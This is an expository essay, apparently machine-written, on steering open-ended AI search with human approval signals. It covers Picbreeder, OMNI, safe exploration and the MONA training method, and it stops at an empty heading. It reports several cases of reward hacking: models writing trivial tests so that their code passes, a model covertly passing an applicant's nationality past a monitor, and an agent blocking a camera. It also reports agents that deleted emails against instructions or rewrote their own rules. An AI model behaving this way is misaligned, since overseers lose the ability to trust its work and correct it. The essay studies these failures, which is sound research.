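# Keeping AI exploration within human-approved regions: safety benefit or discovery cost

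## Open-ended search and the human judgments that steer it

In open-ended search, an AI system keeps producing new artifacts, such as images, programs, behaviours or proofs, without working towards a fixed final goal. People can steer the system by letting human judgments, or a model of them, decide which artifacts it builds on next. Steering may make the system easier to predict and therefore safer to run, but it may also discard discoveries whose worth nobody recognised at the time.

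Most AI research uses what Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call directed search. An engineer writes an objective function, a formula that scores each candidate, and an algorithm adjusts the candidates to raise the score. For an image classifier, the score might be accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up conditions that might produce variety and complexity, and the scoring may not include the result the designer hopes for. The usual model is biological evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction and produced human intelligence as one of many results. Ecoffet and colleagues expect this indirectness to make open-ended search harder to control than directed search.

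### Novelty and learnability

Whether something is new depends on the observer, so Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness relative to an observer in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. The observer watches a system produce artifacts and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

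Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition. Their notation, slightly shortened, is as follows. *A*ₜ is the artifact that appears at time *t*. *M*ₜ is the observer's state of knowledge after seeing everything up to time *t*. The loss 𝓛(*M*ₜ, *A*ₜ′) measures how badly an observer with that knowledge predicts a later artifact, and *e*(*t*, *t*′) is the average of that loss over chance. Novelty is the condition

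$$\text{for all } t < t' \text{ there is a } t^* > t' \text{ with } \; e(t, t^*) > e(t, t')$$

Here the observer's knowledge stays frozen at time *t*. Whichever later artifact one picks, a still later one exists that the frozen observer would predict worse. Learnability is the condition

$$e(t', t^*) < e(t, t^*) \; \text{ whenever } t < t' < t^*$$

A sequence is learnable if an observer who has watched it for longer predicts the same future artifact better. To illustrate novelty and learnability with invented numbers, suppose an observer stops watching after image 100 and then has a loss of 3 on image 200 and 5 on image 900. The sequence is novel because the loss rises from 3 to 5. It is also learnable if watching up to image 800 would have reduced the loss on image 900 to 2.

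Hughes and colleagues use a television set to show why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. A set showing random static is learnable, since the observer gradually works out the statistics of the noise, but after that it shows nothing new. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each switch is novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

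Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A mouse might find aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from them, while an engineering student would learn a lot. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept showing observers new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. DeepMind's AlphaGo is open-ended for human players within the game of Go, because professionals found its moves improbable and improved by studying them, and further training still produced strategies that beat them.

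Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose calling an environment open-ended only if an agent can keep acquiring, at a steady rate, information it needs for higher reward. Their objection is sound if the subject is growth in capability, but their definition presupposes a reward, and many open-ended searches have none that anyone could write down. The observer-based definition is more useful for a dispute about which artifacts people will recognise and keep.

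### Picbreeder

The best-known open-ended search guided by people is Picbreeder, a website that researchers at the University of Central Florida opened to the public on 1 August 2007. According to *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), a small network of mathematical functions generated each picture. For each point on the canvas, the network took in the point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output a colour. Sine functions produced repetition, and bell-shaped curves produced symmetry. The first networks in a lineage were tiny, but random mutations added parts over the generations, allowing the pictures to become more intricate.

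A user saw 15 pictures, selected between one and 14 of them, and pressed a button marked Evolve. The program crossed and mutated the networks behind the selected pictures and displayed 15 new pictures. The user repeated this until a picture seemed worth sharing, then published it. Other users could rate it or "branch" it, which meant breeding their own pictures from it while the original stayed in the archive.

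People breeding images alone usually get bored and give up after 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder got around this by letting users branch from existing images. The average published image took about 20 generations in its own session, but 151 when all its ancestors' sessions are included. By August 2010 the archive held over 7,500 images, 88.1% of which branched from another image. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 images and more than 1,000 users after seven years.

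Individual users sometimes had a goal in mind, but the site as a whole had none. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) traced the ancestry of a skull, one of the site's most admired images, over 74 generations. They found pictures resembling a crescent, a donut and a dish, which users had chosen because they liked them as they were. Woolley and Stanley then set six published images as targets for the same algorithm and replaced the users with automatic selection. The algorithm reached the simpler images with much larger networks than the originals, and it did not reach the more complex ones. Because the experiment both introduced a target and removed human taste from the selection, it does not isolate the harm done by the target. It does rule out the explanation that the algorithm could not make the images.

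Picbreeder's approved region, the set of artifacts that the steering signal favours or permits, was unusually wide because an image could survive if a single user liked it. Filtering by rating would have made the region much narrower. Secretan and colleagues found that top-rated images had on average 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for images in general, so popularity helped predict whether an image would have top-rated children. Yet most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated. The site kept every published image and put eight random ones on its front page, partly to give unpopular images a chance. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, have since rerun the site with AI models in place of the users.

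### Four steering signals

Direct selection, as on Picbreeder, is the simplest way to steer a search. A person chooses among the artifacts, and the search continues from those choices. This takes human attention, and how well it works depends largely on how the system combines different people's choices. Secretan and colleagues compare Picbreeder with the Living Image Project, an earlier site that pooled 300 votes before each new generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, the Living Image Project had completed 25 generations, and users with opposing preferences could cancel out each other's votes.

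Replacing some of that attention with a machine usually involves reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so as to raise the expected total

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for the present step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns nothing now can still be worth learning if it sets up a large reward ten steps on.

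A reward model supplies the reward when nobody can write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with video games and simulated robots, and their procedure runs as follows. The agent acts. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and indicates the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that fit these choices. If the clips' predicted rewards add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the model puts the chance that the person prefers clip 1 at

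$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

so a lead of one point means a probability of about 73%. Meanwhile the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour yields new clips to compare. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With about an hour of it, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which a reward formula is hard to devise. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) applies human feedback to a different target: the search learns from people which differences between artifacts count as variety, and then spreads out along those differences.

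A third method is to ask a language model, trained on vast amounts of human writing, what people would find interesting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses one to choose practice tasks for an agent. The system first measures learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each task, and is more likely to select tasks with more progress. The language model then receives a list of tasks the agent already does well and predicts which of the remaining ones people would find interesting to learn next. The system multiplies the weight of every "boring" task by 0.001, so at equal learning progress the agent practises a boring task about once for every thousand times it practises an interesting one. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to tasks that the system invents. A model compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it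 is interestingly different.

In one test, set in a simplified version of Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 dull variants, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. Agents whose tasks came from OMNI did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. The researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were worthwhile, and the dull ones were repetitions, so the test is better evidence that OMNI can recognise repetition than that it can recognise a valuable oddity.

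Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared a language model's judgments with those of mathematicians, using Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. The model read only the statements of two theorems from the same branch of mathematics, one listed and one unlisted. It rated the listed theorem higher in about 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A simple statistical model using measurable features, such as the length of the proof and the range of subfields it draws on, reached 78%, and combining the two gave 81%. The language model dated from 2024, and a current one may well do better. The result suggests that the model had learned a real part of mathematicians' taste, but that a search relying on it alone would miss some theorems that mathematicians single out.

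All of these signals stand in for what people care about, and optimising a stand-in can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt, which might discover that it can puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. Language models do similar things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the testing of language models, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.6% of cases and a variant with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This comparison covers one family of models on one benchmark, so it only suggests a link to reinforcement learning.

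An approval reward is a response to this problem. The overseer, meaning the person, group or model whose judgment supplies the steering signal, looks at one action and scores how useful it seems for the rest of the task. The score must not depend on what the action turns out to cause. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on this rule, in which the agent maximises only

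$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

the immediate reward for the present step plus the overseer's approval of it. Rewards from later steps drop out of the sum. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only by way of steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance, and it gains nothing from preparing a trick that would pay off later. The overseer need not decide quickly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from human scores, a trained model, prediction markets or whole research projects.

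The same rule would have made the skull harder to find, because an overseer who wanted a skull and scored each picture on how likely it seemed to lead to one would have had little reason to approve a crescent.

People disagree about whether steering an open-ended search is worth the narrowing, or loss of variety, that comes with it. Some argue that a system that keeps surprising its observers will eventually surprise them with something harmful, so narrowing is acceptable in exchange for predictability. Others argue that too much is lost, because the most valuable artifacts often descend from ones that nobody would have approved for the purpose, and developers who do not steer will be free to find them. The discovery cost of steering is the valuable artifacts that a search would have found without it but does not find with it. Farquhar and colleagues accept both considerations and describe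 a frontier between an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions do good.

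## What "human-approved" means: liked, understood, permitted or safe

The safety argument for steering assumes that the artifacts people approve of do less harm than the ones they reject. Whether that is true depends on whether "approve" means that people like an artifact, understand how it works, permit its use, or correctly judge it to be harmless. The first three are facts about the people judging, while harmlessness depends on what the artifact does. Most steering signals measure something close to liking. Examples include a click on a picture, a choice between two video clips, and a language model's guess about what people find interesting.

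### Where the four properties come apart

People can like an artifact that harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a flattering AI model with one that did not flatter, in conversations about interpersonal conflicts. Participants trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again, but they became less willing to repair the conflict. One possible reason is that the flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The experiments measured intentions, so the harm to actual relationships is uncertain. But a reward model trained on these ratings would have favoured the flattering answers.

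Ecoffet and colleagues mention more drastic cases from biology. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production. People released cane toads in Australia to deal with an existing problem, but the toads did great ecological damage and did not solve it. In both cases, people approved of the results they expected.

People can also dislike something harmless. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, describe a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. Most people would not want it brought that way, so a search that learned from their preferences would avoid it, without making anyone safer. Sometimes approval has nothing to do with safety. Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025), in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, built a tool for exploring the patterns that simulated chemical reactions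 and similar systems produce. A user might ask for images that are 30 to 40% dark, but an image that is 50% dark is no more dangerous.

Whether people understand something also doesn't determine whether it is useful or safe. Expert commentators took AlphaGo's Move 37 for a mistake, but it helped win the game. Conversely, a weapon is just as dangerous when everybody understands it. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a society in which scientists study whatever they like and share every result, and note that those results could include better methods for making biological or nuclear weapons.

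Permission usually depends on passing tests, and the tests can go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied programs that must check whether they have permission before each protected action. Language models edited the programs over several rounds to make them cheaper to run or easier to maintain, and an edited version could replace the old one only if it passed all the tests. One money-saving edit stored the result of the permission check and repeated the check only when a version number changed. This was safe under the original rules. After four rounds, the researchers changed the rules so that somebody elsewhere in the system could withdraw permission without changing that number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 now took unauthorised actions, while the unedited programs remained correct. Programs edited by Claude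 Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by leaving permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

Open-ended search builds on what it has stored, so the same team also studied archives. In 22 of 48 search histories, a selection rule based on old test scores kept choosing an unsafe program up to the hundredth edit, although the archive contained a correct one. Choosing by fresh scores removed all 22 failures on the team's main tests, but 6 of the 48 chosen programs were still unsafe on independently composed tests. An archive therefore needs new checks whenever the conditions of use change, and even those checks cover only what the testers thought of.

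### Soft preferences and hard boundaries

An approved region also needs enforcement. A soft preference makes artifacts outside the region rarer, while a hard boundary forbids them. OMNI's multiplier of 0.001 for boring tasks is a strong preference but still a soft one, because the agent can still practise a boring task.

The tool that Morel and colleagues built restricts exploration much less. At each step it varies an earlier pattern, chosen half the time from all earlier patterns and half the time only from those inside the user's region. In tests on one simulated chemical reaction, 13.7% of the new patterns fell inside the region, against 5.6% for the same method without the preference. When the researchers always started from inside the region, they found more variety there but much less overall. They kept the even split partly because users change their minds, and patterns from outside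 the old region may be useful for exploring a new one. This policy is sensible for matters of taste, but it would be a poor one if a single pattern outside the region could cause a disaster.

Hussonnois and colleagues use a soft preference to teach simulated robots a varied set of skills. Slightly rewritten, their reward is

$$r = r_{\text{diversity}} + \alpha \, r_{\text{preference}}$$

The first term rewards skills for taking the robot to different places or states. The second is a reward model's estimate of what people prefer. The number α sets how strongly those preferences steer the robot. At zero they have no effect, and as α rises the robot's skills fit them better but become less varied. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) gets a similar weighting from videos. A network learned to distinguish desirable from undesirable behaviour using fewer than eight clips, and its output was then used to adjust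 the reward so that simulated robots favoured desirable behaviour.

Many systems combine the soft and hard forms. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged robot teach itself ways of walking in five hours of real-world practice. They defined the safe states by hand, essentially as those in which the robot was upright. The robot's store of skills excluded all unsafe states, which is a hard boundary. During training, however, unsafe states only incurred a penalty, with a weight that rose when the robot was breaking the safety constraint, so it could still fall over while learning. A search can therefore have a hard boundary on the behaviours it keeps but only a soft one on those it tries, and a robot gets damaged while trying them.

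Anthropic makes a similar division in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It relies mostly on the model's judgment and reserves "hard constraints" for a few especially high-stakes behaviours. It includes these constraints because fixed rules can make behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but keeps them few because rules can work badly in unanticipated situations. Likewise, in search, a mistaken soft preference makes some valuable artifacts less likely to be found, while a mistaken hard boundary rules them out entirely. Hard boundaries therefore make most sense where the harm is severe and people can define it in advance.

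### Selective discovery

Even a well-placed hard boundary doesn't help if the only way to tell which side an artifact is on is to try it. Ecoffet and colleagues call this the problem of selective discovery, which is how to find desirable points in a search space without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. Evaluating a picture usually does no damage, but evaluating a program that controls a robot means running it, which may break the robot. An overseer can then keep the program out of the archive, but that doesn't undo the damage, so the search needs a prediction of harm before the trial. Ecoffet and colleagues ask how far a search can avoid catastrophic evaluations, and what it would take to do so with a given level of confidence.

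Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two benchmarks. One adapts a system that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune built in 2015 using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the space of artifacts into niches and keeps the best artifact found so far in each. In that system, each niche was a category of object, and an image-recognition network scored how strongly each evolved picture resembled each category. The benchmark gives the search a list of desirable niches and a list of undesirable ones, and the designer decides which niches the search should favour when it picks parents for new pictures. The design succeeds if the search reaches high scores in the desirable niches without ever producing a high-scoring picture for an undesirable one. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that considering how niches relate in meaning could help. To invent an example, a designer who wants flutes and forbids rifles might do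 better to breed from oboes than from telescopes.

In the other, simpler benchmark, a program must find as many new behaviours as it can without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

Nobody appears to have published a working version of the MAP-Elites benchmark. Roboticists have come close to the wall benchmark, mostly without referring to it. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) had a simulated six-legged robot learn to walk in all directions while staying inside a circle with a two-metre radius. Before each trial, the program used a model learned from earlier trials to predict where each candidate movement would leave the robot. It discarded the candidates that looked unsafe and tried the most novel of the rest. The robot took an average of 1.0 step outside the circle per run, compared with 908 and 1,039.5 for two similar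 methods without the safety check. It also found slightly more kinds of movement than the better of those two methods.

Avoiding the dangerous area reduced discovery by almost nothing in this experiment, probably because the danger depended on where the robot stood. A movement that would have taken it out of the circle from one spot was safe from another, so the program could save the movement for a safer spot. That would not work for an artifact that is dangerous everywhere. The researchers also gave the program a map of the dangerous area, which most open-ended searches would lack.

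In their comparison of safety rules, hard limits were not always safer than soft ones. The simplest hard rule, which rejected any movement predicted to end outside the circle, was among the less safe. A soft preference for staying far from the edge did about as well as the best hard rules, which also accounted for the direction of safety. A hard rule that relies on predictions fails when they are wrong, but a preference for staying well away from the edge leaves room for error.

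Safeguards reduced performance more in other experiments. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) gave a simulated agent one policy for reaching goals and another for avoiding mistakes. The agent switched to the safety policy whenever the estimated risk rose too high. In a task that involved moving a cart to a given position while balancing a pole on it, the agent reached about 70% of its goals, against 98% for an agent without the safeguard. The researchers attribute the gap to goals that lay close to a point of failure. With stricter settings, the agent made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals. In a simulated drone task, however, it reached almost as many goals with the safeguard as without it, and made at most seven mistakes in a run of a million steps.

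The safety policy had itself learned during two million or more steps of earlier simulation. This is a form of containment, because crashes and other catastrophic trials happen where they do no damage. Similarly, a method described in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016) used simulations to help a damaged humanoid robot find a new way to crawl. It made fewer than 10 unsafe attempts for three kinds of damage and 14 for a fourth. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) reports robots that consistently reached their goals without any violations. A violation represented something irrecoverable, such as tipping over or setting off a landmine. However, those robots had a fixed destination, which is an easier task than finding as many new behaviours as possible.

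In all of these experiments, harm is defined by something a sensor or formula can measure, such as position, tilt or force. Nobody has a comparable measure for the tasks, programs or ideas that a more general search might produce. Zhang and colleagues, who developed OMNI, treat its safety as an open research question. They suggest using feedback from people or other AI models to update the model of what people find interesting, so that the search is less likely to select dangerous tasks. That could work if the feedback is about danger, but feedback about interest alone would again measure only whether a task is liked.

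### When narrowing pays

How much harm an approved region keeps out depends on how closely approval tracks harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are harmful, 50 are valuable and the other 930 make no difference. Two overseers each approve 400 candidates, so their approved regions are equally wide. Each approves 20 of the valuable candidates, so the discovery cost is the 30 valuable ones they reject. Overseer A approves 2 of the harmful candidates and overseer B approves 10. The table also gives the average results of choosing 400 candidates by lottery.

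| | Harmful passed | Valuable passed | Harmful per valuable | Harms prevented | Discoveries lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20 | 50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Overseer A | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 18 | 30 |
| Overseer B | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Lottery | 8 | 20 | 0.4 | 12 | 30 |

Let *h* be the damage done by one harmful artifact, measured in valuable artifacts. If *h* is 2, one harm cancels out two discoveries. The unsteered search is then worth 50 − 20*h*, and the search under overseer A is worth 20 − 2*h*. Overseer A improves matters when

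$$20 - 2h > 50 - 20h, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad h > \frac{30}{18} \approx 1.7$$

For overseer B, the same calculation gives *h* > 30/10 = 3. In general, narrowing is worthwhile when *h* exceeds the number of discoveries lost divided by the number of harms prevented. If *h* is 2, the unsteered search is worth 10, which overseer A raises to 16 and overseer B lowers to 0.

Overseer B is never the best choice, even when *h* is above the break-even figure of 3. Above 3, B's selection beats the unsteered search, but both have negative value, so it would be better not to run the search at all. Below 3, B's selection is worse than no steering. Overseer A is the best choice whenever *h* lies between about 1.7 and 10. A little algebra shows that, in general, steering can beat both an unsteered search and no search only if it lowers the number of harmful artifacts per valuable one. Overseer B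 raises that number and does worse than the lottery, as might happen if people's taste drew them towards harmful artifacts, as it drew them towards flattering answers. The benefit of narrowing depends on how well approval tracks harm, which is hard to judge from the width of the approved region.

The example treats all harms as equal, although one catastrophe could outweigh everything else in the table. It also assumes that rejecting a candidate prevents the harm, which is false if the damage happens during evaluation. Finally, it counts only the 30 valuable artifacts that the overseers rejected, not later ones that might have descended from rejected candidates, as Picbreeder's skull descended from a crescent.

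One experiment by Hussonnois and colleagues allows a similar calculation with real results. A simulated agent learned to move around a circular room with four hazardous areas. A second program, which had no information about the hazards, then used those skills to reach 1,000 random goals. With unsteered skills, it reached 99.5% of the goals with an average hazard score of 12.01. With skills learned under the combined reward, it reached 98.5% with a score of 6.7. Steering therefore lowered the success rate by about 0.2 percentage points for each unit of hazard removed. Another method learned from the same kind of preferences but put them first and added variety afterwards. It reached 68.9% of the goals with a score of 3.86, losing about 3.8 points per unit of hazard removed compared with the unsteered skills. Since both methods relied on similar approval, how a search applies its steering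 signal also matters.

This experiment used a formula in place of human judges, and the formula rated behaviour higher if it travelled far and avoided the hazards. This built harm avoidance into approval. When the researchers gave the reward model less feedback, it predicted the preferences less accurately. With only 40 comparisons, the steered skills fitted the preferences about as poorly as the unsteered ones.

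## The argument that predictable search is safer search

Narrowing a search is worthwhile only if its overseers approve what is safe and reject what is harmful. The main reason to expect this is that steering makes a search more predictable. The argument has three premises: a steered search stays close to what its overseers can predict, overseers can check what they can predict, and they will stop anything they find to be harmful.

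Each premise may hold only part of the time, and the failures compound. Suppose overseers foresee 90% of the harmful artifacts a search would produce, recognise the harm in 90% of those, and stop 90% of the ones they recognise. They stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the harmful artifacts. If they recognise the harm in only half of what they foresee, the figure drops to about 41%, and perfect foresight would raise it only to 45%. Making a search more predictable therefore adds little safety when overseers often fail to recognise harm.

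### Why novel artifacts are hard to predict

According to Sheth and colleagues, open-ended search is unpredictable by definition, because novelty requires that an observer who stops watching gets worse and worse at predicting later artifacts. A common measure of the observer's prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the artifact. The loss is about 2.3 for an artifact that seemed 10% likely and about 4.6 for one that seemed 1% likely. If a system makes scientific discoveries through open-ended search, some may be benign and others may help people make dangerous biological agents, and an observer at the start can't tell which it will produce.

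Sheth and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an observer can at least infer from the fixed reward that high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour. This helps less than it seems to, since observers of AlphaGo, which had a fixed reward, could predict that it would try to win but not which moves it would play.

The novelty condition is also weaker than the word "unpredictable" implies, because the loss can grow slowly and stay bounded. A loss that rose from 3 to 3.1, then to 3.11, then to 3.111 and so on would satisfy it. Real overseers also keep watching, and if the search is learnable, their predictions improve as they go. A search could therefore remain open-ended without ever getting far ahead of an attentive overseer. But if steering kept every artifact within what an overseer who had stopped learning could already predict, the search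 would no longer be open-ended for that overseer. To keep the search open-ended, steering can at most slow the surprises enough for people to learn from them. Sheth and colleagues suggest one way to do this, a "complexity budget" that limits how much successive artifacts may differ.

Their second point is that a safety judgment can expire. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm an artifact does. The risk that an observer with knowledge *M*ₜ sees in a later artifact is the expected harm

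$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[\,h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\,]$$

and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if this is no higher than some threshold ε. Certification fails if, for some *t* < *t*′ < *t*\*,

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon$$

If the threshold is 1, for example, the overseer might expect a harm of 0.4 from artifact 50 and 3 from artifact 500. Approving the system based on artifact 50 would then be a mistake.

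Both estimates in this formula use what the overseer knows at time *t*, so the formula describes a danger the overseer could in principle foresee. It leaves out the worse case, in which the overseer wrongly expects artifact 500 to be harmless. Novelty alone also doesn't make an earlier judgment outdated, since a search could keep producing new, harmless pictures forever. Sheth and colleagues accept this point for a version of the formula that measures departure from human values instead of harm, which follows from novelty and learnability only with a further assumption about values. Still, if later artifacts may differ in kind from the ones people tested, a test at the start can't cover the whole search, and overseers have to keep repeating it.

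Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents involving OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. In one, a user had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed its contents and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither agent was searching for novelty, so the incidents are evidence about long-running agents in general, but they show that a safeguard can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

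Ecoffet and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that designers can foresee what a search will produce. They compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, because the designer's influence passes through several stages. The designer starts with an ideal objective, such as a useful and harmless robot, and gives the algorithm explicit incentives, such as a reward for surviving, in the hope that they will lead there. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents acquire their own incentives. Hunger, for example, helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in rich countries today more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Even a designer with perfect control over the explicit incentives would therefore be uncertain about the incentives of the resulting agents.

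Animal breeding, by contrast, suggests that selection can steer a trait that breeders can see and select for in every generation. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and they tamed foxes in only 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence as a whole too mixed for a firm conclusion. They propose testing the question directly by running a search for a fixed period, copying it, continuing the copies with different random numbers, and measuring how far they drift apart. If steered copies stayed closer together than unsteered ones, that would support the claim that steering makes a search more predictable.

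Whether human steering makes a search predictable would depend on the steering signal. Picbreeder's users approved every ancestor of the skull image without foreseeing the skull, so approval at each step is not enough. To keep a search predictable, the signal has to depend on what the overseer can foresee.

### How MONA rewards foresight

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the Google DeepMind training method that uses approval rewards, is the most thorough attempt to build such a signal. Farquhar and colleagues picture the space of all possible strategies with a spotlight on those that human experts can understand. AlphaGo showed that reinforcement learning doesn't stay in the spotlight. MONA tries to keep the agent inside it, while research on oversight mostly tries to widen it by helping people judge more complicated behaviour.

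MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues define as undesired strategies that earn a high total reward and require at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. Ordinary training can teach such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that follow, whereas MONA counts only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

Suppose an agent must write tests for a program and then write the program, and that later rewards count in full. In this example, with invented numbers, careful tests earn a reward of 0.9, and the agent's program then passes 60% of them, which earns another 0.6. Trivial tests also earn 0.9, but the program passes all of them and earns 1. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for that step,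 which is 0.9 for both kinds of test, so it favours neither. If the overseer gives slightly more approval to careful tests, MONA favours those.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA limits what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward by controlling it directly. Under ordinary training, an agent has control incentives over the present situation and reward and all later ones, whereas a MONA agent has them only over the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. A control incentive exists wherever a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward used to train that action. Under ordinary training these paths continue through every later step, but under MONA they end at the present step because later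 rewards aren't used to train the action.

Farquhar and colleagues point out two gaps that the theorem leaves. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a human rater expect good results. Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will never occur, because an action might earn approval on its own merits and happen to set up a hack that the agent can complete later. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation, because long hacks that look good are hard to find by luck.

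### The test-writing and loan experiments

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that newer ones have since surpassed. In both, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward from the second step also affected the training of the first.

The test-writing task drew on 1,149 short programming problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem. A second, unchanging copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The model then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The researchers kept a separate set of good tests to measure whether the programs really worked. They ran each training method ten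 times with different random seeds.

Ordinary training led to high rewards but bad programs. After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times, followed by a program that passed it without solving the problem. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list, and although its measured reward was lower, its programs did better on the separate tests. The researchers also confirmed that both models had tried the hack during training, so the MONA model hadn't just failed to discover it.

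In the loan task, the model had to decide on applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first wrote a summary that left nationality out, then accepted or rejected the application from that summary alone. A monitor, again an unchanging copy of the model, penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had made up the applications so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

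Over five seeds, MONA reached roughly that limit and ordinary training exceeded it. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. Ordinary training had taught the model to convey nationality covertly through the summary.

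In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, and still passed it on in disguise. This suggests that the monitor didn't teach the model to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before the training began.

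Hacking returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed this model according to nationality. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without using the most informative evidence, which is what happens after the step.

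In a third, simpler experiment, a simulated agent that could block a camera to earn extra reward did so under ordinary training but not under MONA. A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various forms of collusion but settled into competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent.

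These results are good evidence that MONA stops the kind of hack it was designed for, but weaker evidence of how often such hacks occur. The researchers built the tasks so that cheating in the first step would be rewarded in the second, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. In the test-writing task, they also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, because it would otherwise have solved the problems too well for training to improve it. The penalty for long code probably also favored trivial programs.

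### Harm that fits into an approved step
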